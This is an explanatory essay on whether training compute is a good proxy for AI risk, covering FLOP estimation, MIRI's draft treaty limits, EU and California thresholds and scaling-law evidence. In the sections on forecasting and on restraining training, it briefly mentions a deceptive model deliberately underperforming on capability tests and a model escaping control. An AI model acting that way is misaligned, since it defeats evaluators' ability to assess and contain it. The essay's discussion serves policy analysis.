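# Training compute as a proxy for AI risk: the case for it and its critics

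## What is training compute, and how do treaty drafts use it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

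Lawmakers in the European Union and California use training compute to decide which models deserve special scrutiny. Some advocates of an international halt to dangerous AI development want to forbid any training run above a set amount of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published one such proposal as a full treaty text in November 2025. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at most intellectual work.

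The operations themselves are harmless, so a limit on them makes sense only if models that take more operations to build are also more dangerous, and if models that take fewer are safe enough to leave alone. The case for such a ban depends on how far both assumptions hold.

### How to estimate the number

A language model consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers by which it multiplies its input. In training, the model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, are enough for a good estimate of the computation required.

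Running the model forward over one token costs about 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the model, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again, 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for the whole run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) FLOP, or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

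Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's sub-networks. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, those used for a given token. A model with 700 billion parameters that uses 70 billion per token would have the same result of 6.3 × 10^24.

The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, mainly those that grow with the length of the text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared it with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

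A second method, which requires no knowledge of the model, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, has a peak speed of close to 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and language-model training usually reaches 20% to 60% of the peak. At 40%, training the 70-billion-parameter model would take 2,000 H100s about three months. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Legal limits are a factor of ten or more apart, so an error of that size matters only for models close to a limit.

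Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning steps would miss more than 99% of the computation. Language models now do something similar when they learn by generating many attempts at a problem. No standard method for this exists yet, but Erben and colleagues would count all computation that feeds into the final model's parameters, including the computation used to make data specially for that model. They would leave out abandoned experiments and synthetic data that other developers could reuse.

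### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Success is measured by the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens in text the model has not seen before, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1.8 means about 16.5%. The loss does not specifically measure chemistry, hacking or any other particular skill.

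Post-training is all training after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts. This stage used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of its pretraining compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that learned to reason at length during post-training, they cite an estimate of about 20% of the compute budget.

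Inference means running a finished model. It takes about 2N operations per token, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs some 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. A single answer uses very little compute compared with the training run, but long chains of reasoning and thousands of parallel attempts use a significant amount. A limit on training compute does not restrict this use.

In distillation, a developer trains a student model, typically smaller or cheaper, on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Erben and colleagues propose a counting rule under which the student's total includes the computation used to generate the teacher's outputs for that particular student, but not the computation used to train the teacher.

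An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone may download. Its developer cannot recall it, and anyone with enough chips can train it further.

### What a proxy is, and what it is for

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that people cannot measure. Police use blood alcohol as a proxy for impaired driving because a breath test can estimate it at the roadside. Some drivers over the limit would have got home safely, though, and some under it are dangerous. Compute limits can fail in the same two ways, through false positives, which are harmless models that took more FLOP to train than the limit allows, and false negatives, which are dangerous models that took fewer.

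How serious each error is depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold as a filter that picks out the ten or twenty most advanced models for regulators to examine. A false positive then means some paperwork for the developer and some time for the regulator, and the examination itself corrects the mistake. To address false negatives, a regulator can reserve the right to designate models that the threshold missed.

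A compute threshold can also work as a ban, in which case a model above it is never trained and can't be examined. If the ban blocks a harmless model, its benefits are lost and no test can reveal the mistake. Allowing a dangerous model may be even worse if the ban is meant to prevent something irreversible. So evidence that compute is an adequate filter for choosing which models to examine does not settle whether it is a good enough basis for a ban.

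### Article IV of the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty, article by article, that uses both kinds of threshold. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to administer the rules. The drafters concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They call their numbers best guesses, and they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

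Article IV prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs permission. The state concerned must report it beforehand, hand over the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing, and they check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during the run and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP have no oversight. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^22 FLOP would take around a week on 16 H100s, which implies 8-bit arithmetic at about half the chips' peak speed. At that pace, the same chips would need about two years to reach 10^24.

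Post-training has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. The drafters included it because between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them had open weights. A treaty cannot undo their release, but it can forbid large improvements to them. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 240 billion tokens. By the estimate above, Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B used three times the limit.

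According to the notes, the lower limit is for models that predate the treaty, but Article II defines post-training more broadly, as any training run after a model's pretraining, and also counts all further training of older models. Read literally, the text would forbid a developer to pretrain a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then post-train it with 2 × 10^23, although the sum is well under 10^24. Neither article has a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could propose five post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Inspectors would see all five and could refuse them, so developers could exploit this gap mainly with runs below 10^22 FLOP.

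Some other provisions bear on how strictly the number binds:

- The technical body may authorise exceptions for activities that it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and these may exceed 10^24 under supervision.
- It may also change the thresholds, subject to an American or Chinese veto. In an emergency its director can change them at once, for thirty days.
- Operations in low-precision formats count in full, so a developer cannot halve the total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.
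- Unauthorised development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

The last of these legally presumes that any model trained above the compute limit is dangerous, so a party that exceeds the limit cannot defend itself by arguing that its model was harmless. A separate article of the draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

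### The same unit in existing law

The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher threshold for a milder purpose. Under *Article 51* (consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission can also put a model in that class regardless of its training compute, and must amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. *Article 55* requires providers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global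 turnover or €15 million.

Under European Commission guidelines, a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP determines whether a model that can generate language or images counts as a general-purpose model.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and now in force, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run, a summing rule that the MIRI draft lacks. Developers of models above this threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The legislature foresaw false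 negatives, finding that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

| Training FLOP above | Where | What the line triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | Advance report, inspectors' approval, monitoring |
| 10^23, post-training only | MIRI draft | Prohibition |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Status as a general-purpose model, with basic duties |
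| 10^24 | MIRI draft | Prohibition |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports; a published risk plan for large companies |

The 70-billion-parameter model from the worked example, at 6.3 × 10^24, shows how far apart these thresholds are. It would use about six times the compute that the MIRI draft allows. Its developer would have the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model in Europe, and none under the California law. Scher and colleagues list two real models that also fall between the MIRI and European thresholds: DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft counts about 30 models above the European threshold as of 2025, the first of which was GPT-4.

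### From operations to harm

Inferring danger from a FLOP count requires three assumptions. The first is that more operations lower a model's loss. The second is that lower loss brings greater general ability, meaning ability across many different tasks. The third is that general ability brings particular hazards, such as competent help with a biological weapon, a serious cyberattack or the automation of AI research.

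Erben and colleagues, who favour compute thresholds, describe a strong correlation between pretraining compute and loss. They call the correlation between compute and average performance over many tasks weak, though still good enough to predict benchmark results, and they do not consider compute a reliable guide to performance on single tasks. They judge that the relation between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood".

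A ban on training runs above a compute threshold works only if large runs tend to produce dangerous models and smaller runs don't. The second condition must hold even if developers of smaller runs use better algorithms, a stronger model's outputs or a lot of compute at inference.

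## Why would a treaty ban training by compute and not by danger?

A treaty against superintelligence could simply forbid people to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer a limit based on abilities, and the first article of their draft does ban the development of superintelligence outright. But an inspector cannot apply that ban to a model that does not exist yet, so the draft adds a number of operations. The case for the number depends on four claims:

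1. Nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it.
2. Once a dangerous model exists, governments may be unable to contain it.
3. Inspectors can know a run's compute in advance and check it, and more compute generally brings more ability.
4. Dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows, and nobody can easily hide the chips that would supply it.

The claims about prediction and containment are reasons to intervene before training, whichever measure is used to set the limit. Only the claims about compute are reasons to limit the number of operations used in training.

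### Forecasting what a model will do

Developers forecast a large model's loss by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their losses and extending it. In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI gives two reasons why this does not amount to a forecast of danger. First, a loss means little by itself, so the forecaster has to connect it to benchmark scores and then show that the benchmark reflects what the model can do in the world. Second, the curve assumes that algorithms and data stay as they were in the small runs, but in practice both keep improving. MIRI concedes that solid predictions might become possible if a halt stopped that improvement.

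Abilities can also appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear because answers are marked only as right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. The article responds that people often care about the coarse measure, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. A finer measure would also help forecasters only if they had picked the right one beforehand.

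A treaty could instead let runs above 10^24 FLOP start and test the model partway through, as the MIRI draft does for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. But it is much easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this point and adds that a developer, or a deceptive model, may underperform on purpose. A model that passes can also improve afterwards, and the paper cites estimates that post-training can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button", objects that tests for dangerous abilities cover only the dangers that someone has thought of.

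Testing during training can still catch some dangerous models. But passing these tests is only weak evidence that a much larger run is safe to finish, which is not enough if the finished model could do irreversible harm.

### Why training is the point to restrain

Peter Barnett of MIRI, who co-wrote the draft, develops the claim about containment in *The Closing Window* (2026). He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to build another model that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual AI chips), but running the finished model takes only a few. A government that wants to prevent training has to watch a small number of very large data centres. To prevent use, it would have to watch every cluster big enough to run a copy, and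 the draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

Even if a developer deleted every copy of the model, a rival government would have no way to be sure. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies, because developers spread the model over different chips and save it at intervals. A developer could secretly keep one much more easily than an outsider could steal one. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

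This is the best-supported part of the defence because it relies on present facts about chips and file sizes, while the rest relies on forecasts. It has two limits. First, a few GPUs can run one copy of a model, but a group that wanted thousands of copies to do AI research would need far more. Barnett acknowledges that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. Second, the argument assumes that the treaty will be in place before the first catastrophically dangerous model is built. Barnett's plan lets people keep using existing models because they are not dangerous in this sense. If one of them were, governments would have to police inference anyway, and a limit on training would lose much of its appeal.

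### What compute offers a regulator

Heim and Koessler list six useful features of training compute. It correlates with ability and therefore with risk, it is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training. It is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same algorithms gets a less able model, whereas a developer can make a model fail a benchmark on purpose without making it less able. Outsiders can check it, since a company that rents out chips can see how long a customer used them without seeing the customer's data or design. Finally, it tracks cost, so a threshold can spare small developers.

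The last advantage, that small developers are spared, holds for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not for one of 10^24. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million. MIRI estimates that a run at its own limit of 10^24 would cost around a million dollars, which many start-ups and some universities could afford.

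Verification is also less clear-cut than the list suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, points out that outsiders can sometimes repeat a test of a model's abilities, while checking its compute may require access to the developer's computing resources. Which is easier to check depends on whether somebody already monitors the chips. Inspectors would do so under the MIRI treaty, while nobody may be doing so under ordinary regulation, so compute suits a treaty of that kind better than it suits most domestic laws.

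Another reason to use a number is that states bound by a ban on "dangerous" training could each judge their own projects harmless. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI rules in New York as a warning that a policy may achieve little if the regulated companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. Scher and colleagues note that arms-control treaties often use numerical caps to avoid disputes over wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement, a measure of their weight.

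The naval treaty is a closer precedent for a compute limit than the test ban is. The test ban set its limit in kilotons, which measure explosive force, and that force is what makes the weapons destructive. The naval treaty limited a ship's weight, which only indicates how powerful the ship is likely to be. FLOP are even less direct, because they measure the computation used to train a model and not any property of the model itself.

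### Two conditions for a limit that works

As Barnett explains, a training limit prevents dangerous models only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train and every model that someone could train below the limit remains harmless.

Either condition can fail without the other. If engineers learn to spread one training run efficiently over many clusters too small for inspectors to watch, a dangerous model might still take 10^26 FLOP, well above the limit, but nobody would need a large data centre to train it. If better algorithms reduce the requirement below 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train the dangerous model in a monitored data centre without exceeding the limit. The requirement will eventually fall that far if efficiency keeps improving at least threefold a year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites.

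Governments could respond to spread-out training runs by monitoring smaller clusters or capping the memory of unmonitored ones. They could respond to better algorithms by lowering the compute limit. Both remedies would eventually stop working. Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of runs.

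### Choosing a limit without knowing the requirement

To ensure that the models it permits are harmless, the treaty has to set its limit below the compute that a dangerous model needs. MIRI says nobody knows how much that is, either for superintelligence or for a model that could automate AI research. Its reasoning is precautionary, like that of a driver in fog who brakes hard because there is a cliff somewhere ahead. MIRI admits that its limit is "a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty starts. It also admits to gambling that secret research after that date will not make 10^22 FLOP enough, since training runs below that level have no oversight.

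Some invented numbers show how the reasoning works. Suppose that the compute needed for superintelligence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10^23 and 10^29 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so that each of the six factors of ten has a probability of 1/6. A limit fails if the requirement lies below it, because someone could then train superintelligence legally. For a limit of 10^L, after g tenfold gains in efficiency, the probability of failure is:

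P = (L − 23 + g) / 6

A limit of 10^24 fails with probability 1/6, and a limit of 10^26 fails with probability 1/2. A tenfold gain moves the whole range down to between 10^22 and 10^28, which raises the 10^24 limit's probability of failure to 1/3.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them set an amount of compute above which training would be illegal, and the highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest.

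| Training limit (FLOP) | Proposed by | Failure probability in the illustration | After a tenfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10^27 | Miotti; Aguirre | 2/3 | 5/6 |

The results depend entirely on the assumed range, and experience already casts doubt on its low end. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and MIRI did not consider the frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense. If the range for 2025 methods really starts at 10^25 FLOP, a limit of 10^24 cannot fail at first, or even after a tenfold gain in efficiency. After a second tenfold gain, it fails with probability 1/4. The drafters are therefore knowingly banning some runs that would be harmless with 2025 methods in order to leave room for better ones. These include methods that appear before the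 treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagines would be one or two years after the proposal.

In the original illustration, lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 cuts the probability of failure by a third. The lower limit is worthwhile if the harm from superintelligence is more than three times the value of all the models it forbids. Someone who expects human extinction would consider this condition met for almost any plausible value of those models. But the same reasoning would also justify a limit of 10^23, which removes the remaining sixth, so it provides no stopping point.

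The comparison with driving also leaves out the downside of a halt. Braking delays a driver by a few minutes, while Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last decades. MIRI acknowledges that too low a limit would forfeit a huge amount of value, and it wants the world to have the most advanced models that do not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. But without an estimate of the requirement, it cannot show that 10^24 meets that aim better than 10^23 or 10^25.

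### The lowest limit that inspectors could enforce

Precaution alone could justify a very low compute limit, but a treaty's limit has to be one that inspectors can enforce. A reader who commented on MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough for superintelligence. One H100 running at a realistic 40% of its peak speed could perform that many operations in about three days, for around $130 at the rental price above. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a home computer could do the same work in one to four weeks. Inspectors could not prevent this, and the commenter concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing such a limit.

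The lowest enforceable limit is probably much higher than 10^20 FLOP. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips would likely be easy to find. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, and one of 1,000 would take 12 days. The MIRI limit is therefore close to the lowest that inspectors could enforce against a determined cheat. MIRI acknowledges that higher limits are easier to monitor, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000, but it chose not to give much weight to this.

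If superintelligence can be trained with less compute than inspectors can police, no enforceable compute limit would prevent it. That possibility is therefore a reason to restrict research that might reveal such a method, or to look for protection that doesn't depend on controlling training, rather than to set a lower limit.

### A filter for scrutiny, or grounds for a ban?

Most published defences of compute thresholds do not defend a ban. Heim and Koessler think training compute is the best available first filter, but they also call it "a very crude proxy" for risk. They argue that the worse a measure tracks risk, the less burdensome and final its consequences should be, and that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. The MIRI draft goes against both recommendations by banning training above an unusually low threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler described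 a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 as very cautious and the most likely to burden harmless models, and they were considering reporting and testing duties, not a ban.

They do accept some precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers can drop them when tests show they were unnecessary. The EU's AI Act lets the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the MIRI draft allows no such argument.

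Bommasani and colleagues are even more skeptical. Their report concludes that cost-based thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone", and that if regulators use compute at all, it may work best as an easy first screen. They object that text, image and other models require very different amounts of compute, and that developers increasingly rely on inference, distillation and synthetic data. In public comments on the draft, some people considered compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but everyone who addressed the subject acknowledged serious flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of a regulatory measure that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference have become more important.

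Even Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which defends the thresholds against critics, calls it foolish to use compute alone to decide whether a company may release a model. It recommends testing every model above a threshold and restricting only those the tests show to be dangerous. The law journal article likewise treats a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny.

Part of the objection is that risk depends on circumstances that a FLOP count doesn't measure. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to misuse a model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society has prepared. These circumstances matter a great deal for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but much less for superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This part of the objection is therefore fairly weak against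 a ban aimed only at superintelligence. It is stronger when someone justifies the same ban by the misuse of less powerful models.

A more serious problem is that a ban makes it harder to learn whether the threshold is set correctly. When a threshold only triggers tests, each large model that proves harmless is evidence for raising it, and Heim and Koessler expect regulators to raise thresholds for this reason. Under a ban, those models are not trained, so regulators don't get that evidence. The MIRI draft lets its technical body test new models to revise the limits, but apart from special exceptions, those models will all come from below the limit. Testing them can show that the limit is too high, but cannot directly show that it is too low.

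A ban also gives developers a reason to get more ability out of each permitted operation, whereas a duty to report large runs gives them little reason to avoid such runs. The more they succeed, the less accurately the limit tracks danger. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of compute-based controls on military AI, warns that a proxy becomes brittle when regulators treat it as the thing to be governed. Regulators could lower the limit in response, but *Small models, big threats* (2026) concluded that limits low enough to block attacks with small models would significantly disrupt many harmless uses. It compared the compute those attacks would take with the needs of ordinary work such as spam detection, speech transcription and protein-structure prediction.

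Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter, after which experts examine the finished model and decide what restrictions it needs. MIRI's main reply is that this examination can come too late. The order works for most hazards, because a company can keep the model to itself during testing, but it fails if the model can escape control or its developer cannot prove that it has been deleted. Scher and colleagues also consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low, because a high limit might lead to human extinction, while a low one would deprive the world of useful models.

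The draft's exceptions and adjustable limits reduce the harm from false positives, and people could keep using existing models. But the exceptions again require a judgement about danger, because an official has to decide which activities are safe. This is manageable for a narrow system, because people can infer much of what it can do from its purpose. The exceptions do little for the developer of a harmless general-purpose model, who can't cite a narrow purpose and has no finished model to test.

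Al Ramiah and colleagues answer a different criticism, that a fixed number soon goes out of date. They accept that compute is an indirect proxy and would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. When a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute, the panel would lower the limit, using broad tests of ability to decide by how much. The panel would not have to recognise a dangerous ability in advance, although they leave open which tests to use and want a substantial safety margin until testing improves. The panel would also have to keep lowering the limit as training became more efficient. Three tenfold gains in efficiency would bring a limit of 10^25 FLOP down to 10^22, which 16 H100s can reach in a week.

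## How closely does training compute track general ability?

Both the MIRI limit and a limit that an expert panel keeps revising rest on the assumption that models trained with more operations are generally more able. Researchers have tested this assumption by fitting formulas that predict a model's loss, and by comparing compute with finished models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics or programming.

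### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts loss. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

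For the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.084, so the predicted loss is about 1.86. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with ten times as much compute can multiply both by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The predicted loss then falls to 1.81, and the probability that the model typically assigns to the right token rises from 15.6% to 16.4%.

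| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the compute | 22 billion | 4.7 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.93 |
| Worked example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.86 |
| Ten times the compute | 221 billion | 47 trillion | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.81 |
| Same compute, smaller model | 7 billion | 150 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.92 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss remaining above E, so the gains get smaller. Even with identical algorithms and data, a FLOP count does not determine the loss. The smaller model in the bottom row takes as much compute as the worked example, but its loss is about what the original proportions would achieve with a seventh of that compute. Developers often accept some extra loss because small models are cheaper to run.

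The constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed the data from one of DeepMind's graphs and found that the published formula fitted it badly. The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these, ten times the compute lowers the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model from 1.93 to 1.89, a reduction about a quarter smaller than the original formula predicts.

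Both versions describe DeepMind's models, which shared a basic design and were trained on the same collection of text. The largest had about 16 billion parameters, so the worked example extrapolates well beyond them. A better algorithm or cleaner text would change the constants. Testing the model on different text would also change E, since computer code, for example, is more predictable than conversation.

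Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at science problems and programming. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### Families that share a recipe

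Compute predicts benchmark scores best when one developer trains several sizes of model in the same way. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability. Within each family of models, this measure rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which accounted for more than 90% of the variation (R² > 0.9). This held even for specialized families such as StarCoder, which was trained on code.

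Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score for general ability that the research institute Epoch AI publishes. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The method therefore puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

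score = σ(s × (G − H))

G is the model's general ability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, s is a slope that differs between benchmarks, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They didn't use compute in the fit, so a correlation between G and compute is not an artifact of the method.

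They then fitted the line G = k × ln C + b, where C is training compute, to three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The slope k was between 0.12 and 0.20, with an average of 0.168. At the average slope, ten times the compute adds 0.39 to G. GPT-4 has a G of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a G of 2.65, so a tenfold increase equals a little over a third of the difference between them. The slope is a rough estimate because it is based on only twelve models.

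Meta released eight Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* extrapolates the trend in their performance to a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. It finds that GPT-4.5 performed as well as the trend predicted or better. Similarly, GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 higher than GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale, where compute alone would predict a gain of 0.39. But GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and better algorithms should have added something over that time. GPT-4.5 is therefore weaker evidence for the power of compute than its scores alone suggest.

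### Comparisons across developers and years

A treaty has to apply to every developer, and developers use different training methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

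The effect is large, but compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among those of ten major developers. Differences between individual models explained much of the rest. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to reach the same score. An efficient model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI limit, could therefore score as well as an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^25.

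Developers also differed in how efficiently they used compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and Microsoft was 60 times as efficient. Part of Microsoft's advantage may come from the compute used to build other, stronger models, which the formula 6 × N × D does not count. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that those stronger models had generated.

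In the same analysis, compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the top of the rankings. This is the best statistical support for the view that frontier ability requires enormous training runs, but it depends on a doubtful figure for GPT-4.5's training compute. In the data, the top-scoring model's training compute grows nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 at around 4 × 10^27. Ten times the usual estimate for GPT-4 is only about 2 × 10^26. If the lower figure is right, compute contributed about a third less to the improvement than the analysis implies. An overestimate would also help to explain why GPT-4.5 looks inefficient in the results.

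*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) makes a simpler comparison using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the rise was about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend. On both tests, newer models outperformed older ones trained with the same compute.

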